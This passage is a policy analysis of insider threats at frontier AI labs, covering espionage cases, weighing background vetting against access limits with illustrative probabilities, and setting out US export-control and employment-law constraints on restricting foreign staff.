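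OpenAI reported no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If that holds, the limits on digital access either worked or were never tested. The weakness was in physical access to a conference room. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but cameras recorded him nearby about half a dozen times in September. The complaint also describes footage from a camera that OpenAI installed after the device was discovered, which showed him going in and checking behind the television. OpenAI had a rule about who could use the room, but evidently nothing at the door to enforce it.

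Executives used the room for leadership meetings and government briefings, where they regularly discussed sensitive research and unpublished progress. Even a lab with a very secure enclave for its weights could lose its plans through a device in such a room. The soundproof rooms that RAND recommends for the most sensitive discussions also need locks that open only for listed people, a camera outside, and regular searches. OpenAI's staff found this device about two days after someone installed it, so searching evidently helps.

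The complaint also alleges that for about a month, until September 16, Alfozan asked an internal AI assistant about meeting rooms, their capacities and executives' calendars. Each question may have seemed harmless, since staff book rooms every day. The assistant may have made the search easier, but it also left investigators a record of it. A lab that limited such a tool to calendars the employee could already open would reveal less and still keep the record.

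### Workers hired under someone else's name

Ding, Li and Alfozan all worked under their own names, but North Korea has used stolen or invented identities on a large scale. It sends skilled programmers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to apply for remote jobs at Western companies. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it connected so the worker seems to be in the country. Most of the wages go to the North Korean state.

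In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison for an operation she ran from her home. The Justice Department said the operation used 68 stolen American identities to place workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. That is an average of four or five companies per identity. Each employer sees only its own payroll records, but a tax agency could see the same person holding several full-time jobs.

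In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced cases in which North Korean workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies. An overseas conspirator had accessed restricted technical data at one of them, a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The workers' main purpose is usually to earn money, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had also copied company code and demanded payment for its return.

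Ordinary pre-hire screening can miss people who use someone else's identity, because it checks the history they claim without confirming that it is theirs. In July 2024, KnowBe4, which sells security training, published an account of mistakenly hiring such a person. It held four video interviews with the applicant and commissioned a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The applicant's photograph was an altered stock image. On the day the new laptop arrived, the worker began loading malicious software onto it. The security team cut the machine off about 25 minutes after the first alert. The company said that no data had been lost, partly because new employees start with very limited access.

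KnowBe4's access limits thus appear to have worked after its vetting failed, although this account comes from the company itself. But an in-person identity check would have prevented the hire at much lower cost, for the price of a flight and a hotel night. A lab can require every new employee to collect their laptop in person, and compare their face with their documents and interview recordings before handing it over. An impostor in another country cannot easily pass this check, and it does not depend on foreign archives or the candidate's nationality.

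Access limits themselves depend on this identity check. A two-person rule works only if the two accounts belong to two people. If a team of impostors got two jobs at one lab, it could file a request under one name and approve it under the other. Logs would also be much less useful, because they would point to an American whose identity had been stolen, while the real worker was beyond the reach of US courts.

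An in-person check would not have stopped anyone else in this section. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Snowden were the people their documents described.

### The answers side by side

| Case | What a check at hiring could have found | What the person could reach | Which limit would have reduced the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Communist membership, known only from a distrusted source | Enrichment theory, then the core of the bomb design | A bar on moving between compartments, with a modest effect |
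| Hall | Almost nothing, since he had not yet decided to spy | Implosion experiments and wider discussion | Compartments, with a partial effect |
| Greenglass | Membership of a Communist youth group | Parts of the explosive charges | Little beyond the narrow access he already had |
| Snowden | Possibly more than the 2011 review found, but not his later motive | Files across many NSA systems | Two-person approval for bulk copying, and fewer administrators |
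| Ding | Nothing relevant, since his ties to the Chinese companies came later | Confidential files that his job opened to him | Narrower file access, and approval before files leave |
| Li (alleged) | Probably nothing | Secrets about the Grok models | Compartments, and cutting access on resignation |
| Alfozan (alleged) | A verifiable American career, and perhaps contacts at home | A meeting room he had no authority to enter | Locks, cameras and searches of rooms |
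| North Korean workers | That the applicant was not the person named | Whatever a remote programmer's account opened | Few permissions for new staff |

A hiring check could plausibly have been decisive only for Fuchs, Greenglass and the North Korean workers. These three cases in eight should not be treated as a rate, because the table contains only insiders who were discovered.

Discovering an insider can take a very long time. None of the Los Alamos cases in this table had been discovered by 1948. American codebreakers uncovered Fuchs by reading Soviet cables years after the war, and his confession led investigators through a courier to Greenglass. The same cables pointed to Hall. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him and the public did not learn his name until the 1990s. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Soviet spy at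 Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, about 75 years after he started work there.

The missing cases also differ from the known ones. Copying files leaves traces in logs, while repeating an idea at dinner leaves almost none. Suppose ten insiders copy files and another ten only talk, and employers catch six of the copiers and one of the talkers. Six of the seven public cases, or 86 percent, would involve copied files, although only half of all the insiders copied any. Someone who relied on the public cases would spend too much on file controls. The cases at Google and xAI may mislead labs in the same way.

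The table also omits cases that precautions prevented. Newspapers don't report on the candidate who withdrew when a lab asked him to appear in person, or the engineer who decided against copying a file because a colleague would have had to approve it. The table therefore makes both vetting and access limits look less effective than they are, by an amount nobody can calculate from it.

Companies also decide which incidents the public hears about and what to call them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three published a letter arguing that the abrupt dismissals could discourage staff from raising safety concerns. The company and the researchers would presumably disagree about whether to count the dismissals as insider cases.

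## Can access limits replace background vetting?

Hiring checks would have missed most of the insiders in these cases, and narrower access would have reduced several of the losses. A lab could conclude that it should put all its effort into limiting access and stop vetting people, which is the strong form of the proposal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Thiergart and colleagues and Just Security all keep some vetting, but the strong form still deserves a test, because each step in the argument for it is at least partly true:

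1. Some employees have histories that no private investigator can check.
2. Checks miss people whom a state has planted, and people who turn malicious after joining.
3. An insider can do no more harm than his or her reach allows.
4. A lab can limit everyone's reach in the same way, whatever their background.
5. Limiting reach costs a lab less than refusing to hire people it can't check.

The claim about limiting everyone equally is the weakest, because a lab always needs a few people with broad access. How much those people matter depends on whether an adversary can identify and target them.

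### What a check can still find

An investigator who gets no answer from a foreign university can still learn a lot about a candidate. Thiergart and colleagues want every employee to complete a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long form for US security clearance applicants. The lab would then check the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Many of the useful questions are about the present, such as debts, second jobs and current contacts abroad, so the lab doesn't need old archives to check those answers.

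A dishonest candidate can lie on the vetting form, but then has to keep the story consistent for years. If the lab catches the lie, it can move the person to a less sensitive job without having to prove espionage.

A stronger argument against vetting is that a state can choose agents whom the lab's checks are unlikely to catch. Suppose 30 percent of applicants have unverifiable histories, and a check catches half of the malicious applicants with verifiable histories but none of the others. If malicious people were equally common in both groups, the check would catch 35 percent of them. If a state sent only people with unverifiable histories, the check would catch none of them. The lab could distrust everyone in that group, but it would then penalize many honest people to stop a few malicious ones.

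A state can also send someone whose record is real and easy to confirm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe adversaries who train their own people and help them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. The researchers consider this expensive but highly effective. A state that does it on a large scale can use agents it trained long before it took an interest in a particular lab.

Checks at hiring also can't detect recruitment that hasn't happened yet. In one form of extortion that RAND describes, an adversary persuades an employee to break a rule in a way that seems trivial. The adversary then tells the employee that it was a serious offense and threatens to report it unless the employee keeps helping. Government vetting has limits too. RAND's examples of people who cooperated with an adversary include two who held clearances: Ana Montes, a US military intelligence analyst who acted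 out of conviction, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who wanted money.

Vetting can continue after hiring, though. The SL5 draft's screenings are 13 months apart, so if an adversary recruits a custodian at a random time, the next screening is on average six and a half months away, which is long enough to copy a great deal. A duty to report foreign contacts could work sooner, because it gives an employee who is being drawn in a routine reason to talk to the security team before the adversary can use a first small breach to pressure them. This only works if the lab treats such reports as normal, since an employee who expects to lose access for reporting a contact will probably stay quiet.

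The limits of background checks are therefore a good reason to spend less effort on old records and more on identity, present circumstances and conduct after hire, but not to stop vetting staff.

### Where reach fails to limit the harm

The claim that a person's access limits the harm they can do is nearly true by definition when that person acts alone and uses only their own permissions, but it is less reliable when they work with others.

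An employee with no access to weights can still help outside attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real attacks usually combine several techniques, and that an adversary may use an insider to gain initial access to a network. An office assistant could connect a small device to a meeting-room socket, or tell a foreign agency which custodian is in debt. Each act needs little access, and the damage depends mostly on the outsiders' skill, so a lab that judged this assistant only by the files he could open would underestimate the risk he poses.

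Two insiders can also combine their access, which would let them defeat a two-person rule. RAND's researchers warn that an adversary may need only one knowledgeable employee to steal a research insight.

A lab can't limit everyone equally, even if it applies the same need-to-know rule to all staff, because the chief executive needs to know more than an intern. Somebody also has to run the access system, and strict limits can give that group more work, such as escorting every repair technician who enters a protected area.

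A lab that refused to vet staff would still have to choose who gets sensitive access. It would probably choose people who had been there a long time, or whom a manager liked and trusted. This also judges people, but by unwritten criteria, and a rejected employee has no way to challenge the result. It could easily favor people who share the manager's background. Formal vetting can be unfair too, but the lab can at least examine and correct the rules.

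Limiting staff access is better than refusing to hire people. Just Security argues that policies that make labs unwilling to employ foreigners would push researchers abroad, with China as the main alternative. China recruits through programs such as Qiming and has pursued leading researchers with no Chinese ties. But a lab can hire people and still vet them, applying the strictest checks only to the most sensitive jobs.

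Vetting only custodians excludes far fewer people than vetting all staff. Suppose one in ten suitable candidates has an unverifiable history, and the lab won't let such people be custodians. To fill 20 custodian jobs, it would pass over about two people, and could employ both elsewhere. If it applied the same standard to all 1,000 of its jobs, it would turn away about 100 people.

### An illustration with invented numbers

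Nobody knows what percentage of a lab's staff would steal the model weights if they could. If it were 0.2 percent and 1,000 people had access, the lab would expect to have two such people. The chance of having at least one would be 1 minus the chance that all 1,000 are honest, or 1 − 0.998^1000, which is about 86 percent.

The lab could vet all 1,000 people, cut the number with access, or require two people to act together. With a two-person rule, a theft needs at least two malicious people in the group. The chance of that is 1 minus the chance of having none or exactly one. For 20 people this is 1 − 0.998^20 − (20 × 0.002 × 0.998^19), or 0.07 percent.

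| Arrangement | Chance that the group contains enough malicious people |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people have access, and any one can copy the weights | 86% |
| The same, after vetting that halves the malicious share | 63% |
| 20 people have access, and any one can copy the weights | 3.9% |
| 20 people have access, and two must act together | 0.07% |

This case most favors replacing vetting with access limits. Vetting a thousand people reduces the risk by about a quarter, while cutting the access list to 20 reduces it by more than 95 percent without the lab learning anything about anyone's past. Adding the two-person rule lowers the risk to about one in 1,350. Vetting the 20 as well would lower it to about one in 5,000, but few labs would spend much on that improvement.

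Vetting the other 980 employees would do almost nothing to protect the weights, because those employees can't copy them. It would also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the check flags half of the malicious people and 5 percent of the honest ones. Among 1,000 employees, it would flag about one malicious person and 50 honest ones, and the lab would have no easy way to tell them apart.

The group has to include everyone entitled to request access. If the group has 200 people, the chance that at least two are malicious is about 6 percent, more than 80 times the chance for a group of 20.

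### When an adversary chooses its targets

The 0.2 percent figure covers people who happen to be malicious, but not the risk that a foreign agency will identify the 20 people with access and target each of them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 operations in its class 4 each year. A frontier lab should expect some of these to be aimed at it.

Suppose the agency has a 5 percent chance of compromising each custodian, by planting, bribing or blackmailing them. This figure is also invented. The next table compares it with a 2.5 percent chance, assuming that vetting halves the rate.

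| How many custodians a theft requires | Chance at 5% each | Chance at 2.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 40% |
| Two | 26% | 9% |
| Three | 7.5% | 1.3% |

With the same 20 people and the same software, the risk under the two-person rule is 26 percent in this case, compared with 0.07 percent against chance insiders. Vetting now matters much more, because it lowers the risk from 26 percent to 9 percent.

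Vetting also reduces the risk of theft by a larger share when the theft requires more people. It cuts the risk by a little over a third if one custodian is enough, by two thirds if the theft requires two, and by more than four fifths if it requires three, because every accomplice has to pass the check. If vetting halves the chance that each person would take part, it cuts the chance for a given pair to a quarter and for a given group of three to an eighth. Vetting custodians therefore reduces risk by a larger share at a lab with a good approval rule than at a lab without one.

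Vetting's flags are also more likely to be correct when it covers a small group that is under attack. With the same error rates as before, a check on these 20 custodians would on average flag two honest people for every malicious one. About a third of its flags would be correct, compared with 2 percent when the lab checked everybody.

Someone who thinks access limits can replace vetting could reasonably propose tightening access further, for example by requiring a third custodian. That lowers the risk from 26 percent to 7.5 percent, slightly lower than vetting does with a two-person rule. But adding vetting would then lower it to 1.3 percent, so the lab would still have a reason to do both. Each extra approver also slows legitimate work.

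The lab could also cut the group to ten. If each custodian's chance of being compromised stayed at 5 percent, the risk that at least two were compromised would fall to 8.6 percent. However, the agency could then spend twice as much effort on each person. If that doubled each custodian's chance to 10 percent, the risk would return to 26 percent.

The best answer to the risk of collusion is to have the system pick the approver at random, so that a malicious custodian needs luck as well as an accomplice. If each of 20 custodians has a 5 percent chance of being malicious, the chance that one attempt succeeds is about 1.9 percent, and vetting lowers it to 0.5 percent. Random selection is a large improvement and requires no questions about anyone's past, but it works only for requests that go through approval software. If the lab has split a key so that any two shares can rebuild it, two dishonest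 holders can choose each other.

The calculation makes one simplification that favors access limits and one that favors vetting. It treats each custodian's chance of being compromised as independent, but a compromised custodian could help recruit a colleague or recommend an accomplice for a vacancy, so the risk from a group is larger than the table suggests. It also assumes that vetting works as well against a state that has prepared its people to pass as it does against anyone else. If vetting lowered each custodian's chance only from 5 percent to 4 percent, the risk that at least two are compromised would fall from 26 percent to 19 percent. That is a much smaller gain, but still useful when the lab has only 20 people to check.

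Access limits make deep vetting unnecessary for most staff but more valuable for the few others. Most staff still need an identity check, since approval rules and logs depend on knowing who uses each account.

### Planted staff in research compartments

For research knowledge, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also put access limits ahead of clearances, based on expert judgment, not a calculation. Compartments are their "primary structural defense" against planted staff at insight level 4, and clearance is added only at level 5. They consider clearance the more direct defense because it is meant to keep planted staff out, while compartments limit what those staff can learn if they are already inside.

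Compartments reduce the size of a loss but not its probability. If a lab has 500 researchers and each again has a 0.2 percent chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 63 percent, with or without compartments. Without compartments, that person might learn everything, whereas ten compartments of 50 people would limit them to about a tenth. The chance that any particular compartment has a malicious member is 9.5 percent.

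A two-person rule can help protect weights, but it can't improve these odds, because staff don't need a colleague's approval to remember what they've learned. Vetting is the main way left to lower the chance that a given compartment contains a thief. So it makes sense that RAND, at level 5, asks for clearance or an equivalent check for access to specific insights, not for every job at the company.

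Even at level 4, RAND keeps the screening of new staff alongside compartments, and adds a duty to report certain relationships, closer monitoring for signs of insider risk, and strict rules on international travel. The specialists on RAND's panel overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying are among the main risks to insights. They also agreed that labs should invest in personnel security, monitoring, and how they handle departures.

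The order in which RAND introduces these measures doesn't establish that compartments work better than clearances, because it could equally reflect what a company can do by itself. A lab can write an access list this week, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that building a supply of cleared staff will take sustained investment long before the lab needs them. Some level 5 measures may also be impossible without government help.

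### Vetting in proportion to access

A lab can match the depth of its background checks to what each person can access, instead of vetting everyone deeply or vetting nobody. Thiergart and colleagues do this by assigning jobs to five Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5). In their scheme, a lab reviews each job's level every year and whenever its duties or access change significantly.

| Level | Screening | What the employee agrees to |
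|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) and SenL-2 | Background form and basic checks | Confidentiality, and an acknowledgment that the lab monitors work systems |
| SenL-3 | Background form and somewhat deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel, and acknowledging the two-person rules |
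| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | The same interviews, with the most frequent rescreening | Also special procedures for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring increases in the same way. At the lowest two levels, the lab periodically repeats criminal-record checks and audits accounts. At SenL-5, it closely watches what custodians do on the protected systems. If warning signs appear, the lab can suspend access while it investigates. Outside companies that develop critical components must also assign levels to their staff, so the scheme covers some people the lab doesn't employ.

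The frequency of rescreening varies little between levels. SenL-1 staff are rescreened every 18 months and custodians every 13, which over ten years comes to six or seven rescreenings for SenL-1 staff and about nine for custodians. The levels differ mostly in the depth of the checks and the daily monitoring.

The illustration suggests that the task force asks too much of employees at the lowest levels. Collecting a detailed background form from every employee adds little protection for weights that most of them can't reach, and it creates records that could be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Similar records on every employee of an AI lab, including their debts and foreign relatives, would help an adversary decide whom to approach. A lab could reasonably collect such details only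 from people at the upper levels and protect the records as strictly as its research.

Just Security proposes three levels of scrutiny. It starts from the risk that foreign employees obtain controlled technology, so it focuses more on what people can get a model to produce.

| Who | Scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Their status, and government lists of restricted parties |
| People who query unreleased models, or test models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber dangers | A review of travel, continuing contacts and financial ties involving certain countries |
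| The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and criteria adapted from those the government uses for clearances |

The top grade includes people who could disable safeguards, even if they could never copy the model. This is sensible, because a lab that considered only theft might give them no special scrutiny.

The middle grade could be very large. Labs use their own models internally, often in versions more capable and less restricted than the public ones. If most engineers work with an unreleased model every day, most would need a review of their foreign contacts, and the burden would no longer be limited to a small group. A lab could reduce the number of people it has to vet by giving most staff only released models, or an internal version that keeps the public safeguards.

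Access limits can also temporarily replace vetting. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access before a check is finished, if the lab adds compensating controls. A new engineer could start work on public data or in a confined test environment while the lab confirms references. The lab can then wait for a slow foreign university to answer, and an honest candidate doesn't lose the job because of the delay.

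### Who would vet the custodians

The SL5 draft of March 2026 left open whether private vetting is good enough for the people with the most access. A revised requirement, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research and sets out two routes. In the first, the government uses powers it already has to investigate custodians and decide whom to trust. The task force expects this route to give the strongest assurance, but it needs the government's participation and possibly a new law. In the second, labs apply the Sensitivity Levels on their own. They could start without the government, though the task force thinks information from the government would help greatly.

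The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which examines how the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, notes that this work will often require clearances "that only U.S. citizens can obtain". Many of the researchers with unverifiable histories are not citizens, so a lab that required a formal clearance for its custodians would exclude them from those jobs whatever an investigation might have found.

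However, government agencies could in principle check a non-citizen and give the lab a recommendation without granting a clearance. Even without foreign records, they might know something about the person from other intelligence. Just Security argues that federal help with vetting would be especially valuable for foreign employees.

For the private route, Thiergart and colleagues ask what would count as equivalent screening for non-US citizens and for staff in offices abroad, but they don't propose an answer. Each obvious answer has a weakness. A lab could accept a clearance from the employee's own government, as US arms-export rules sometimes do. This would work if the government were a close ally, but the clearance would be worthless if that government were the one likely to be spying on the lab. A lab could rely on interviews alone, but an agent trained by a state for years will probably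 interview well.

A lab could instead require a fixed period of verifiable history, say seven years, in any country whose institutions answer background checks truthfully. A researcher with an unverifiable childhood and seven documented years in the United States would qualify, and so would a newly arrived Canadian with seven documented years in Canada, because the rule depends on the quality of the evidence rather than on citizenship. It would miss an agent willing to wait seven years, and Linwei Ding's case at Google showed that a long clean record doesn't guarantee trustworthiness. The lab would still need its approval rules and logs for people who qualified.

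Lead time matters for both approaches, given the task force's six-month target for reaching level 5. The Institute for Law & AI found that even the government's expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, and that clearance timelines are badly suited to bringing in many outsiders quickly. A lab can remove 980 people from an access list in an afternoon, but it can't vet 20 custodians well that quickly. It would do better to vet more people than it needs. For example, it could vet 30 people and give 20 of them access. The other ten would have no access to the weights until they replaced someone who left.

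## Nationality, export controls and employment law

An access tier based on jobs puts the same limits on an American, a Canadian and a Chinese custodian. US export law can force a lab to treat them differently, because it restricts some information according to the recipient's citizenship and immigration status. A lab may make a tier depend on nationality when a license requirement covers the material in that tier. In most other cases, doing so risks breaking employment law. Nationality is also a poor guide to whose history an investigator can check.

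### Deemed exports and foreign persons

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. The deemed-export rule treats showing a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as an export to China. If the company would need a license to send the design to China, it needs one to show it to the engineer.

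Under US export controls, "foreign person" excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (people with green cards), refugees and people granted asylum. It includes engineers on temporary work or student visas. On the day one of these engineers receives a green card, the lab may show them technology that required a license the day before, although nothing about their history has changed.

The wait for a green card depends largely on where a person was born, because Congress limits each country's share of the yearly total. People born in China or India often wait years longer than others, and a Canadian citizen born in China generally waits in the Chinese line. Two engineers hired on the same day can therefore remain foreign persons for very different lengths of time.

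The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so they treat an engineer who was a Chinese citizen before becoming Canadian as Canadian. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons and related technical data, count every citizenship a person has ever held, so they would treat the same engineer as both Canadian and Chinese.

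Most of what a lab's staff see needs no export license. Published research falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and companies can share technology that is not on the Commerce Department's control list with nationals of most countries. The harder problem is that a model can produce controlled information on request. Just Security gives the example of testing a model's chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber capabilities before release, which could reveal controlled information to the tester.

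### Technology control plans

Companies that make weapons, aircraft and chips have dealt with the deemed-export rule for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS guidance lists six elements of such a plan, which an AI lab could adapt.

| Element | What it could mean at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named executive is responsible for the plan and can stop a project |
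| Physical security | Locked rooms for weapons-related tests |
| Information security | Access tiers, and logs of what staff ask models and what the models answer |
| Personnel screening | A check of immigration status and government lists, with deeper checks for sensitive jobs |
| Training | Staff learn to recognize controlled information and report it |
| Self-evaluation | Regular audits of whether anyone has reached material they should not have |

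In other industries, access logs usually need to record only who opened a stored file. An AI model, however, can generate controlled information that was never in any file, so Just Security recommends recording prompts and answers. The logs would then contain controlled information themselves, and the lab would have to apply the same rules to the security staff who read them.

A foreign person may need a license to do a job that requires controlled material. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up somewhere else. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

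The ITAR are stricter than the EAR, with a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. Because a lab can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR, Just Security suggests keeping some employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model. They could still use the model for other things.

Access tiers reduce the number of licenses a lab needs. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are foreign persons spread evenly across its jobs. If controlled material circulates freely, the lab might need up to 300 licenses. If only 40 jobs involve that material, the lab would need about 12.

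### The June 2026 episode

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement that covered a lab's own staff. Officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees at US labs from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order issued on June 2. That order created a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government before release.

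On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either of its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to a foreign person anywhere, including an employee in the United States. The order covered deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg.

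Lutnick did not explain the security concern in detail. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

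The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no quick way to tell them apart from everyone else, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. It also cut off its own foreign-person employees.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic's foreign-national employees could use Mythos 5 again without a license, as could approved organizations and their foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so for the next four days an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the model the company had been offering to the general public.

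Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, including those on deemed exports, on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

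In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but letters to individual companies can skip that step. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. A lab therefore has to plan for another such letter, which could arrive without notice.

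### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on a new reading of the law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm found no earlier case in which Commerce had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill pending in Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS did not already have it.

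Under the older reading, a lab asks what a foreign employee actually received. An engineer who uses an unreleased model to tidy a spreadsheet has received no controlled technology, and the reading affects only a small number of jobs. Under the June reading, opening the model is itself the export, so even that use requires a license, and the rule could affect every foreign person at the company.

Mayer Brown also offers a narrower interpretation, that BIS was responding to the cyberattack capabilities of these two models and not claiming power over AI models in general. Commerce had cited a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported capabilities gave this concern some factual basis, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person in the world.

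An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Rep. Liccardo wrote to Lutnick on June 18 that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The withdrawal of the order on June 30 may have left the courts with little reason to rule on whether Commerce had exceeded its authority.

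In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of advanced models on the export control list. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it, including its entry for model weights, effective November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Labs can no longer cite that entry as a reason to keep foreign persons away from weights.

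The November rule requires licenses for chips shipped to certain data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power abroad. Because the rule regulates hardware, it does not settle whether using a model is an export, and the theory behind the June letter remains untested.

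### Three employees

How export rules apply to a person depends on their current legal status, while the result of a background check depends on whether an investigator can confirm their past. The two often lead to different results for the same person, as three hypothetical employees show.

| Employee | Do export rules restrict access? | Can an investigator confirm the history? |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen who arrived as a refugee at 30 from a country whose archives burned | No | Only the years since arrival |
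| A Dutch engineer on a work visa, with complete school, tax and court records | Yes, for controlled material that needs a license | Yes |
| An engineer born in Ohio whom a foreign agency recruits a year after hiring | No | Yes |

The former refugee may be honest, but a planted agent could tell the same story. Export rules do not restrict her because she is a citizen, but 30 years of her history are still missing. A lab that used nationality instead of vetting would give her full access and restrict the Dutch engineer, whose history it could check thoroughly.

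A lab that required both US citizenship and a complete history would keep the engineer from Ohio, the only disloyal one of the three, and exclude the other two. Approval rules and monitoring could still limit what he took.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer awaiting trial over the recorder at OpenAI, is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The deemed-export rule would therefore have treated him like an American.

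His arrest still led to calls for limits on foreign staff. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, urged technology companies to focus on hiring US citizens, according to World Journal's *OpenAI工程師裝竊聽器 曝美科技公司僱到間諜的風險*, a Chinese-language account of Washington Post reporting. The same article reports that Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had in April called foreign employees a national strategic asset and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them.

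Mulligan's proposal would change people's status under export controls without making their histories easier to check. It could still improve security a little, because employees are harder to threaten when their right to stay in the country no longer depends on one employer or visa. Luckey's and Maguire's proposal would exclude many people with well-documented histories, and a company that adopted it as a strict rule would probably break the law.

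### What employment law forbids

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with at least four employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. It protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and permanent residents, though permanent residents can lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The Act doesn't give this protection to people on temporary visas, so a lab may generally refuse to sponsor visas. A lab may also choose a citizen over a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified, but it can't reject a better-qualified refugee just because she is not a citizen.

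The act allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A lab's own security policy is none of these. The SL5 Standard is voluntary, so a lab that adopted it and recruited only citizens as weight custodians could not use the standard to claim this exception.

The act covers hiring and firing but not ordinary working conditions, so it may not apply when a lab moves an existing employee to a lower access tier. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act does cover working conditions, and it forbids discrimination by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer under Title VII must show some harm to the terms of the job, but the harm need not be significant. A researcher who lost access to the models she studied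 could probably meet that test.

Citizenship and national origin are legally different. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that a Texas company's refusal to hire a Mexican citizen was not national-origin discrimination, partly because almost all of the company's local workers were of Mexican ancestry. The court warned that a citizenship rule would be illegal if its purpose or effect was to discriminate by national origin. A lab that restricted all foreign persons would have a better defense under this ruling than one that restricted only those from China.

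Title VII has its own national-security exception, which lets an employer turn down someone who can't meet a security requirement imposed under a statute or executive order, such as a clearance. INSA's *Legal Hurdles to Insider Threat Information Sharing* (2020), a paper from an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, explains that the employer must prove that the requirement is genuine and that the person has not met it. The employer must also apply the requirement consistently, and only to jobs it covers. The exception therefore protects a defense contractor that rejects an engineer who cannot get a clearance for classified work, but not a lab that creates its own clearance for unclassified research.

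Non-citizens may also have a claim under Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era civil rights law that guarantees everyone in the country the same right to make contracts. Some federal courts have let non-citizens use it to sue private employers, and others have refused. In courts that allow these suits, a visa holder could challenge a ban that the immigration act permits.

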